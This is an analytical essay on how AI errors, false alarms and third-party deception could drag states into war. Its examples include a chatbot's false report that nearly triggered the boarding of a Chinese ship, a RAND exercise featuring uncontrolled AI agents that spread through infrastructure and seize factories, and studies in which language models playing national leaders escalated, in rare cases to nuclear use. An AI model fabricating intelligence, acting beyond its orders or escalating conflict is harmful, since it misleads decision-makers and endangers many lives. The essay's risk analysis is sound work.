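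In The Maritime Executive's retelling, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely at the report, found that its contents came from AI, and discovered the error. Commanders called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

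The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An analyst reading a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, and a colleague who saw it might ask for the evidence. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable, so by the time the claim reached them, its appearance no longer gave them a reason to doubt it.

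Commanders also had reason to find the claim believable. Faucon and Seligman (2025), in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, reported that American special operations forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the previous November and seized goods going from China to companies that bought supplies for Iran's missile programme. An officer who remembered that raid would have been less surprised by another suspicious cargo from China, and might have asked fewer questions about it.

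The account rests on four unnamed sources. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that two described armed personnel preparing to board, while others confirmed the aircraft. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific, which supplied the original intelligence, did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The ship's name and the exact date are not public.

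Later versions have added errors. Ynetnews dates the episode to "last spring", which a reader in September 2026 could take to mean 2025, but CNN's "this spring" and the war with Iran place it in 2026. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to "nuclear arms" on the ship, but the false report mentioned only components. The false report did not warn of a nuclear attack, and no account suggests that either country's nuclear forces went on alert.

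A source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is a prediction about an operation that never took place. The raid of November 2025 did not lead to war. In April 2026 American forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and President Trump claimed that it carried "a gift from China". Beijing denied this, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026). But an armed boarding of a Chinese ship would be more serious, because China might regard it as an attack on its own sailors. If American troops had then found an ordinary cargo, Washington would have had to explain a raid for which it had no evidence. A diplomatic crisis seems likely and a war much less likely, although shooting on board could have changed that.

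Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. Their letter relies on public reports, so it is not a second source for CNN's story. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia also cited the ship in a letter to the President about his use of chatbots. They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November and wrote that the incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China", as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

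*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification. The article used the episode to argue for cooperation on AI safety, a mild response to a near-raid on a Chinese ship. It appeared months later and nobody had been hurt, so it gives little idea of how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding.

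The senators' letter also mentions an American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. According to public reports, an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data for the strike. Raskin and Garcia put the number of children killed at 123. If the reports are right, software gave officers wrong information about both the school and the ship, and they corrected it in time only for the ship.

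In the ship case, the chatbot answered an analyst's question and people made every later decision, so the chatbot was not rogue. The episode illustrates the fourth route to war, in which officials act on false information from an AI. In the grid case, an analyst in B might ask a chatbot to summarise a thousand pages of network logs. If the answer wrongly named A's intelligence service and went into a formal report, B's leaders might never learn that the claim had come from a chatbot.

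### Counting false alarms

Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater's 1980 report for the Senate Armed Services Committee is still one of the few official counts of false alarms. Over eighteen months in 1979 and 1980, the American warning system produced about 3,700 routine alarms. Officers had to assess 147 of them as possible attacks, and only a handful led to a higher alert for bomber or missile crews. Most false alarms ended at the first check, but the two computer errors got further.

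Other counts are much smaller because they include only the most serious cases. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British institute Chatham House, lists thirteen occasions since 1962 when states came close to using nuclear weapons through error, misunderstanding or inadvertence. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, examined 37 crises and technical incidents in *'On the Brink'—Really?* (2017) and thought most had not been close at all. These studies differ mainly in what they count as close.

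All the counts are probably too low. The United States has declassified more of its records than other nuclear states, so more of the known cases are American. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret for years, and it was probably not the only one of its kind. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have published almost nothing about false warnings.

Nobody has published a count of AI errors in intelligence reports either. CNN's sources said similar errors had occurred before. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for such tools, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. At that volume, even a very rare error would turn up regularly. If one prompt in a million, an invented rate, led to a false claim that reached a commander, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such claims. The real rate could be far lower.

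The military has no common procedure for finding these errors. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that different parts of the military use different systems under different rules. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster because of AI, which leaves less time for checking. Several sources also thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily.

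### What survival shows

No false alarm has caused a nuclear war, but there have been too few serious alarms for this to prove much. Suppose that each of five alarms had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of avoiding war all five times would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Even if each alarm had a 45 per cent chance of leading to war, the world would still have about a one in twenty chance of avoiding it.

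Survival is some evidence that the safeguards work. Suppose it is equally likely at first that safeguards are strong, so that each serious alarm has a 1 per cent chance of causing a war, or that they are weak and the chance is 20 per cent. The chance of surviving five alarms is 95 per cent with strong safeguards and 33 per cent with weak ones, so five escapes raise the probability that the safeguards are strong from 50 to 74 per cent. Twenty escapes would raise it to about 99 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many alarms were serious enough to count, and the historians dispute that number. The calculation also assumes that every alarm is equally dangerous, although an alarm during a crisis is probably much more dangerous than one in a quiet year.

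A more philosophical difficulty is that only survivors can examine the record. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, any observers would find no such war in their past, however great the danger had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this effect an "anthropic shadow". It is weaker for nuclear war than for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, because many people would probably survive a nuclear war and could record it.

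Kempkey and colleagues make a related argument about the Cold War's proxy conflicts, none of which grew into a direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this to management that succeeded, sometimes barely, while the risk remained high throughout. If they are right, the record is less reassuring once the conditions that made management possible have changed. The same argument applies to false alarms, although officials have only minutes to deal with them. The record of false alarms from the years of human analysts and separate sensors is a poor guide to a period in which software combines the evidence before anyone reads it.

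### Safeguards or luck

Tertrais credits human prudence and the systems states built to guard their weapons. On this view, the five episodes show that the safeguards worked. Sensor data contradicted the computer warnings in 1979 and 1980, radar showed the Norwegian rocket heading away from Russia, and somebody checked the intelligence on the Chinese ship. Petrov was also part of the system, because the Soviet Union had put an engineer at the control centre to judge whether an alarm made sense.

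The Chatham House report gives more weight to individuals who used their own judgement, sometimes against procedure, and it warns against relying on such people. Petrov supported this reading. He told interviewers that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders. He believed that another officer might have reported an attack, which would mean the outcome depended partly on who was on duty.

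An escape is lucky if it depended on something nobody had arranged. The check with the satellites and radars in 1979 was not lucky, because the United States had built several kinds of sensor so that one could correct another. Petrov's scepticism is harder to classify. The escape involving the Chinese ship was lucky if an official merely happened to wonder where the report came from, but not if the military always reviews the underlying intelligence before a boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though late. Which of these happened is not public.

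Redundant sensors can be a very strong safeguard. If two sensors each gave one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times, the alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. But this holds only if the sensors fail independently, and several of the recorded failures affected more than one source at once. In the November 1961 alert that Goldstein and Miller described, the Strategic Air Command lost contact with both NORAD and a radar base in Greenland. The lines were supposed to be separate, but they passed through the same relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

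The 2026 chatbot created the same weakness as the 1979 computer. If two analysts had read the public information and the secret intercepts separately, they might have used one to correct the other. Instead, the chatbot combined them into a single claim that appeared to have two kinds of evidence behind it. A second chatbot might not have been an adequate check, especially if it had been trained on similar data or had read the first one's report. Officials found the mistake by going back to the original intelligence, much as NORAD's officers had checked the sensors.

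Whether people doubt a warning depends on how much time they have and what they already expect. The officials who examined the ship report could pause a boarding without giving the other side a military advantage, whereas officers whose screens show incoming missiles may not feel able to wait. A warning was also easier to doubt in 1995 than it would have been in 1983, because fewer Russians expected an American attack. The strongest safeguard against error may therefore be calm relations between the two governments, which better warning technology cannot provide.

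All five mistakes also involved false evidence that nobody had designed to be convincing. The faulty chip produced absurd numbers, and the clouds registered as five missiles when a real attack would probably have involved hundreds. An AI agent that disrupted a warning network by accident might leave similar clues. A person or an AI trying to deceive Petrov could have shown him hundreds of missiles and matching false radar tracks, which would have removed most of his reasons for doubt.

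## Third parties that set states against each other

NORAD's and Petrov's screens showed missiles that did not exist. In other cases, someone did attack a state or deceive its leaders, and officials had to work out whether a rival government was responsible.

### Teenagers in the Pentagon's computers

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least eleven US military computer systems through a flaw in the Solaris operating system. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise and first attributed it to Iraq. The United States was then sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf in the dispute over weapons inspections (National Security Archive, 2023). Part of the intruders' traffic came through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The systems held no classified records, but the armed forces used them for logistics,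 administration and accounting and needed them to deploy, so an Iraqi officer who wanted to slow an American attack might have chosen the same targets.

The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo sent to all its field offices on 18 February, recorded that the scale and timing of the intrusions had alarmed the Defense Department. Officials had rehearsed something similar the year before, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, later said that after about a week his colleagues thought the culprits were probably ordinary hackers, but could not be sure because of the overseas link. Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998) reported that officials said they had no evidence of an attempt to disrupt the deployments.

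Late that month the FBI raided the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. According to a press report in the National Security Archive's collection, agents caught one of them breaking into a computer. Ehud Tenenbaum, an older teenager in Israel, had been guiding them.

The suspicion of Iraq lasted less than four weeks and did not lead to a US attack. Washington did not have to decide quickly, because the intrusions had done no visible damage and it controlled the timetable for any strike. The weapons crisis eased on 23 February, when the UN secretary-general reached an agreement in Baghdad. If the bombing had gone ahead that month, the intrusions would have given the Americans one more reason for it, and the Americans might have found the teenagers only afterwards.

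### A forged clue at the Winter Olympics

The makers of Olympic Destroyer, a program that wipes files, tried to frame North Korea, whereas the teenagers had not tried to frame Iraq. On 9 February 2018 the program paralysed computer systems at the Winter Games in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. Five days later, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) found many leads but no conclusive evidence of who was responsible, and suggested that somebody had mixed the clues on purpose. SecurityWeek listed possible links to hackers from North Korea, Russia and China.

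The best clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. *The devil's in the Rich header*, by the Russian security firm Kaspersky, explains how the firm's analysts found that this clue was forged. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs write a hidden record, called the Rich header, into the file. It lists which versions of the tools the programmer used and how many pieces each one produced. Olympic Destroyer's Rich header was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both.

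The analysts then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a product of the late 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. The attackers had copied the header from the Lazarus program. The analysts also found a second copy of the malware, apparently built less than two hours after the attack began, with a genuine header. They thought the attackers had forgotten to fake it in their hurry.

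Kaspersky published the finding within a month, which removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the attacker. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* records that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020. The United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers on the same day. Russia denied responsibility. South Korea repaired its systems and did not retaliate. Its athletes marched with North Korea's at the opening ceremony, and its government had little desire for a quarrel. It might have been more willing to believe the forged clue a few months earlier, when the North was testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles.

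Forgers have to make every part of a false trail consistent, and these forgers failed. Their failure is less reassuring in the grid case, because the agent really does run on servers in A and its traces would be consistent without any effort on its part. B's analysts would look for signs of forgery, find none, and become more confident that A was responsible.

### Two deceptions that reached Pakistan's leaders

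On 20 December 2016, the website AWDnews published a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. The report should have been easy to reject because, according to Dunya News' *Khawaja Asif makes nuclear threat against Israel*, it quoted Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as Israel's defence minister that May. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, nevertheless posted a nuclear warning to Israel on 23 December, a day before Israel denied the report. He later deleted the post, according to NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences*.

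The error lasted about a day, but Asif did not learn where the story had come from for nearly two years. *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world* (2018), a Reuters investigation published by Arab News, linked AWDnews to a network of more than 70 websites that spread Iranian propaganda in 15 countries. Reuters could not establish whether Iran's government ran the network, and nothing in its account shows that anyone meant to start a confrontation between Israel and Pakistan. The site regularly published hostile stories about Israel, and Asif happened to believe one. Israel and Pakistan share no border and were not in a crisis with each other, so neither had forces in place that a misunderstanding could set in motion.

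On 26 November 2008, gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based militant group, attacked hotels, a railway station and a Jewish centre in Mumbai. They killed 172 people over three days. Late on 28 November, shortly before the siege ended, a hoax caller telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action.

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported a week later that Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. Staff would normally take the caller's number, consult the foreign ministry and ring back. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert, flew patrols with live ammunition and sent the air force chief's plane to bring its foreign minister home from Delhi. Officials spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

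Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, could not reach Mukherjee at first and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When she got through, he denied making the call. *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012) records his reply: "I'm in Calcutta. Would I be preparing for war in Calcutta?" Calm returned about 24 hours after the hoax.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, whom Pakistan had imprisoned over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Investigators told the newspaper that Sheikh, using a mobile phone smuggled into his cell, first called Mukherjee's office and pretended to be Zardari. Indian officials started to verify that call. Sheikh then called Zardari, pretending to be Mukherjee, and afterwards called Pakistan's army chief.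 If this is right, Sheikh attempted a double-sided catalytic attack, which failed on the Indian side because an operator followed procedure.

Pakistan's information minister then treated the Indian precaution as evidence against India. Dawn reported on 6 December that she insisted the caller's number belonged to the Indian foreign ministry. The investigators said the ministry had rung to check on the supposed call from Zardari. They also said they had reached their findings within hours, so the minister may have been defending a story that her own government's investigators had already rejected.

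An official in India's foreign ministry added to the confusion by telling American diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee really had called Zardari. She corrected herself two days later. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reports that the American ambassador suspected she had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari called. Mukherjee accused Pakistan of using the affair to distract the world from the Mumbai attacks.

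Some of the story is still uncertain. Pakistan's military spokesman did not believe that a prisoner could have reached the army chief. Rice's memoir, which Rediff (2011) excerpted, also describes a real cause for alarm. Mukherjee told her that he had sternly told Pakistan's foreign minister that Pakistan was leaving India no choice but to go to war, and that the minister had taken it the wrong way. That genuine conversation took place on the same day as the hoax and sounded much like it, which would have made the hoax more convincing.

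### Pahalgam and the four days of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them Indian tourists, in a meadow near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Survivors said the attackers had picked out non-Muslim men. A group calling itself The Resistance Front claimed the attack online, but withdrew the claim a few days later and said somebody had hacked its account. India regards the group as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba.

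India blamed Pakistan within a day. It suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the rivers of the Indus basin, closed the main land crossing and expelled Pakistan's military attachés. Pakistan denied involvement. Asif, who was defence minister again, suggested that the attack might have been a false flag operation, and the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, offered to join a neutral investigation. India did not accept. It had let Pakistani investigators visit an Indian air base after militants attacked it in 2016, but the visit produced no results.

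On 7 May, fifteen days after the killings, India fired missiles at nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, including the headquarters of the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba, at Muridke, and Jaish-e-Mohammed, at Bahawalpur. India described the strikes as measured and said it had avoided military facilities. The strikes were the first on Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, since the 1971 war, and Pakistan called them an act of war. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft. India later admitted to losses without giving a number.

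Both sides then used drones and missiles against each other's territory. Early on 10 May India hit a series of Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan attacked bases in India. Pakistan's military indicated that Sharif had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal, but Asif then said that no meeting had taken place. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Sharif with a political interest in making his government look restrained, claimed afterwards that officers had had about 30 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. Still, the base was a clear case of entanglement, though nobody has published evidence that India chose it because it was near the nuclear headquarters.

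Donald Trump announced a ceasefire that afternoon. Pakistan thanked him for it, but India said the two armies had arranged it directly by telephone. By their own counts, Pakistan had lost about 40 civilians and India about 20.

The identity of the gunmen is less contested than it was. Indian forces killed three men near Srinagar in July 2025 and said that their rifles matched cartridges from the meadow. In December, India's investigators charged Lashkar-e-Taiba and The Resistance Front, and named a handler in Pakistan. The United States had already listed The Resistance Front as a terrorist organisation and a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba. In the summer of 2025, experts reported to the UN Security Council that governments disagreed. One government said that the attack could not have happened without Lashkar-e-Taiba's support, and another replied that the group was defunct.

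It is harder to establish whether the Pakistani state backed the attackers. No government has published proof that Pakistan's army or its intelligence service, the ISI, ordered the killings, and India's case rests largely on history. A former policymaker told Nayak and Krepon that, after the Mumbai attacks, American officials learned that the ISI had known about the preparations, but not whether anyone senior had directed them. This record makes state involvement in 2025 plausible, but the state's role could have ranged from a direct order to officers who knew of the plan and did not stop it.

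Pahalgam was a catalytic attack only if the militants acted without orders from Pakistan's army, because otherwise there was no third party. If they did act on their own, a handful of men with rifles got two nuclear powers to bomb each other. Militants can benefit from such a crisis even if it ends early. When India mobilised after an attack on its parliament in December 2001, Pakistan moved troops away from the Afghan border just as American forces were trying to trap al-Qaeda's leaders there. In 2008 Bill McQuilkin, a navy captain who ran the Pentagon's crisis team, considered the worse possibility that terrorists wanted Pakistan to move its nuclear weapons out of storage so that they could seize them.

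Forged material also circulated in May 2025, including a doctored video in which a Pakistani general appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. Neither government is known to have acted on any of it, though Johnson's argument about digital deception gives reason to look for effects on the fighting. The real killings, and how India had decided to respond to such killings, explain the escalation well enough without the forgeries.

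### Why India struck in 2025 and not in 2008

| Case | Who acted | Whom officials or investigators suspected | How long the error or dispute lasted | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli one | Iraq, among others | Under four weeks | Investigated |
| Hoax call, 2008 | A jailed militant, according to Pakistani investigators | India | About a day; the blame lasted longer | Put its air force on alert |
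| False nuclear threat, 2016 | A website in an Iran-linked network | Israel | About a day | Issued a nuclear warning on Twitter |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | Russian military intelligence, according to the US and Britain | North Korea, China and Russia | A month for the forgery, 32 months for official blame | Repaired its systems |
| Pahalgam, 2025 | Militants whom India links to Lashkar-e-Taiba | Pakistan | Unresolved | Launched missile strikes |

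Of these cases, only Pahalgam involved killing. The intrusions, the false story and the malware harmed nobody physically, and the hoax call was frightening only because other people had just carried out a massacre. A blackout falls somewhere in between, since most do not kill anyone directly but a long one in winter could. If it did, B's leaders would face a different kind of public anger.

Deaths alone are not enough to provoke retaliation, however, because India held back after Mumbai, where more than six times as many people died as in Pahalgam. India also had better evidence in 2008, including a captured gunman and an intercepted call in which a Lashkar-e-Taiba commander gave the attackers orders. On both occasions, India and Pakistan were bitter rivals with nuclear weapons, and public pressure was intense. After Mumbai, the Indian home minister resigned, crowds protested in several cities,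 and an election was months away.

Nayak and Krepon credit American diplomacy but argue that it worked mainly because India's leaders did not want to risk an open-ended war. Some of the American officials they interviewed also doubted that India had good military options. One thought a strike on Muridke would have meant "a conventional war or worse". India struck Muridke in 2025 and four days of conventional fighting followed, which supports his prediction of a conventional war.

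By then India had twice used force after attacks in Kashmir. In 2016 soldiers crossed the line of control, and in 2019 aircraft bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan. Each time Pakistan's response stayed limited. India had also bought more accurate long-range weapons, and the prime minister, Narendra Modi, had led voters to expect retaliation. That expectation probably matters more than the strength of public feeling, because a leader who has struck before looks weak if he does not strike again. Nayak and Krepon had warned in 2012 that India's calculation could change.

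Delay helps when somebody is collecting evidence that both sides might accept, or is giving leaders a way to back down. After the Mumbai attacks, American officials made a series of visits, and one of them reasoned that India would not attack while Rice was in the region. FBI agents joined the investigation, and the United States passed evidence to both governments. After the Pahalgam attack in 2025, India used the fifteen days before its strikes mainly to prepare them and explain its case abroad. That delay did little to settle who was behind the attack because the two governments never examined the evidence together.

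India's choice of targets also changed what it needed to know. Because it aimed at militant groups, India could reason that the strikes were justified if Lashkar-e-Taiba had sent the gunmen, whatever the Pakistani government knew. Modi made this a policy on 12 May, when he said that India would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. But Pakistan saw the strikes as an attack on the country itself.

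B could follow the same reasoning after the blackout. It might bomb the data centre that runs the agent, and regard this as a limited strike on the source of the attack, without blaming A's government. A's leaders would see a foreign missile hit one of their cities. This could happen without any misattribution, since B could be right that the agent acted alone.

### Provocations that left no trace

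The five cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a provocation leads to war. Provocations that fail quietly rarely become public. The man who deceived Zardari apparently also tried to reach Rice and President Bush, but American operators stopped him. Those attempts are known only because the call to Zardari succeeded.

The distortion could be large. Suppose there were 200 provocations, one led to air strikes, and only one in 40 of the others ever became public. Historians would know of about five harmless cases and one serious one, and might conclude that one provocation in six leads to fighting, when the true rate would be one in 200.

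The record also has a gap in the opposite direction, because historians count a false flag that nobody exposes as an attack by whichever state took the blame. Olympic Destroyer is on the list because its makers copied a header from the wrong decade. If they had forged it better, historians would have attributed the attack to North Korea.

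## Exercises with officials and with language models

No government has yet had to respond to a deadly attack that an AI carried out without orders, but about fifty people have practiced deciding how to respond to one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. Of the exercises discussed here, it most closely resembles the situation B's leaders face after the blackout.

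### RAND's Robot Insurgency

Players took the parts of members of the Principals Committee, the senior group of the US National Security Council that recommends a course of action to the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours, required no preparation and had two turns:

1. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Players discuss who is responsible and how the United States should respond.
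2. A week later, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their aim.

RAND's figures for the four runs add up to 50 participants: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff and 33 analysts, 15 of them junior. Nine of the twelve participants in the third run were junior analysts, and everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

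In every run, the players argued about who was behind the attack, and what they wanted to do depended on the answer. The right-hand column of this table is an inference from the players' plans, not one of RAND's findings.

| Suspect | What players favoured | The cost if China was wrongly accused or wrongly trusted |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The United States has threatened a country whose help it may need |
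| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | The attacker may have joined the coalition |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading | The attacker may learn how the United States defends itself |

The players considered these plans incompatible because the United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait to pre-empt China while asking China to cooperate closely against the agents.

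This changes the threshold for retaliation in the grid example, where B chose only between striking A and holding back. If an AI is spreading through both countries, a mistaken strike also deprives B of the partner it needs to stop the AI, so B should demand stronger evidence before it strikes. However, the players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, because they expected to be worse off if they waited. A rogue AI that kept attacking could therefore make a mistaken strike more harmful and leaders less patient.

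Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players called these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems, including command and communications;
- isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised;
- make plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

A state can do all of this on its own territory without harming an innocent rival. In the grid case, B could disconnect the damaged parts of its grid and protect its radar network. That would give its analysts more time to look for the culprit and find out whether anyone in A gave an order.

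The players doubted that the United States could carry out such measures well. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down many others. It would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are abroad. Several players suggested physical switches, since an attacker who controlled a machine might ignore a command to turn it off.

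Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, opened before any crisis so that both sides would be familiar with the problem. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. These aims conflict, because Beijing might receive a plea for help on the same day it saw American forces moving closer. In one run, players said the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. If so, Beijing might doubt that a message on the back channel came from Washington.

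When the players learned that an AI was responsible, they looked for ways to attack it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, a co-author of the RAND report, examined more closely in his later study.

The exercise had no Chinese team, so the American players could decide to cooperate without anyone there to refuse. With similar attacks around the world, Chinese leaders might have been dealing with deaths in their own country and suspecting the United States, home to several leading AI companies. A Chinese team might also have seen American alerts from the first turn and responded to them before the AI explanation arrived.

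The second turn followed a prepared script, so a group that wanted to confront China would have begun it with the same news as a group that wanted to wait. The exercise therefore did not test whether players could undo a mistake from the first turn. The script also gave the players the right answer after a week, so they never had to decide whether to trust an intelligence report that software was responsible, or what to do if China offered that explanation.

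The players were probably quicker to think of a rogue AI than real officials would be. The exercise was part of a series about advanced AI, and RAND had invited many of the players because of their work on the subject. A real committee would have no such hint, and might already suspect China because of an ongoing dispute.

Smith and colleagues based their findings on notes of the discussions and did not measure the players' views. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The notes show that attribution divided the players and shaped their plans, but not how many of the fifty would have advised the president to act against China in the first week.

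### Restraint after cyberattacks

Earlier research suggests that people are less ready to fight over a cyberattack than RAND's players were. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans were asked how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks on it. The attacks used different means but had comparable effects, and people were less willing to retaliate with force when the attack came through a computer network. Kreps and Schneider call this reluctance a firebreak, a gap that helps keep a conflict from spreading.

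Their result implies that the public would probably be angrier about an air raid than about an equally damaging cyberattack, but a cyberattack that killed people could still provoke anger. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of deaths more directly in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*. They showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks on infrastructure. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and the researchers traced that support to anger more than fear.

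B's leaders would therefore be much freer to wait if the blackout killed nobody. The attack in RAND's exercise killed as many people as the gunmen at Pahalgam, whose attack led India to fire missiles at Pakistan. A government that discovered that software had caused the deaths might face the same anger but have no one obvious to punish.

Public opinion is only one influence on leaders, and officials may decide differently from the public. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a war game in which 580 players worked in teams, each leading a fictional nuclear state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command network was vulnerable to hacking and whether the team had a way to hack its rival's.

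The vulnerability did not make teams rush to use their nuclear weapons before losing them, which is encouraging evidence about the last step in the chain that began with B's radar. But it did lead some teams to let subordinates launch without further orders or to automate part of the process, which could make an accidental launch more likely. Teams that could hack the rival posed the bigger danger because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

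In the radar scenario, that second result applies to A, whose leaders might be tempted to think they could disarm B after breaking into its nuclear networks. However, the players knew which state they were confronting, and a known weakness in a network is less painful than an attack that has killed people. The game is good evidence that fear of hacking need not lead to nuclear use, but it is much less useful for predicting whether an angry government would use conventional weapons against the wrong state.

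In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 experts with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds to manage a crisis after their own side's AI had hurt someone. Working in 48 teams, the experts advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which an American carrier group met many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait.

In the game's first move, the teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese crews. The researchers told some teams that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo, and this affected what the teams did next. The researchers had also varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training in the first move, but neither had a detectable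 effect on the rules that teams recommended.

These teams were in the position of A's government after the blackout, except that their president had ordered the use of the weapon, so they did not have to show that an AI had acted alone. Their behaviour still suggests that A's next steps would depend on how B reacted to the damage. If B seemed determined to escalate, A's leaders might stop trying to explain the accident and start preparing to fight.

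### Language models as national leaders

Human players are expensive and hard to recruit, so several research groups have used large language models instead. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to a prompt. In these simulations, the model chooses a state's actions from a list.

The results are relevant to a crisis in which B's officials ask an AI for advice or let agents carry out parts of the response. They cannot show how a government would treat an attack by an AI from outside, because the models play the governments and every attack in the simulations comes from a state. They also do not show that a model working as an agent would try to provoke a war, since playing a president is a very different task from looking for computing capacity. Even as a guide to the effects of AI advice, the results need careful interpretation, because governments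 have promised to leave launch decisions to people, and a person can reject a model's proposal.

Lamparth and colleagues report that when the US military replaced some human players with computer models in earlier war games, play became more "rational" but also turned nuclear more often. One explanation is that the programs did not account for moral values or human suffering.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations, with copies of a single model running all eight in each run. They tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. Every turn, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model summarised the consequences.

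Each simulation started in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Most of the models escalated within the two weeks, even from the peaceful start, and their sudden escalations were hard to predict. Nations tended to build up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The cyberattack scenario is less relevant to the grid case than it sounds, because another nation had carried out the attack.

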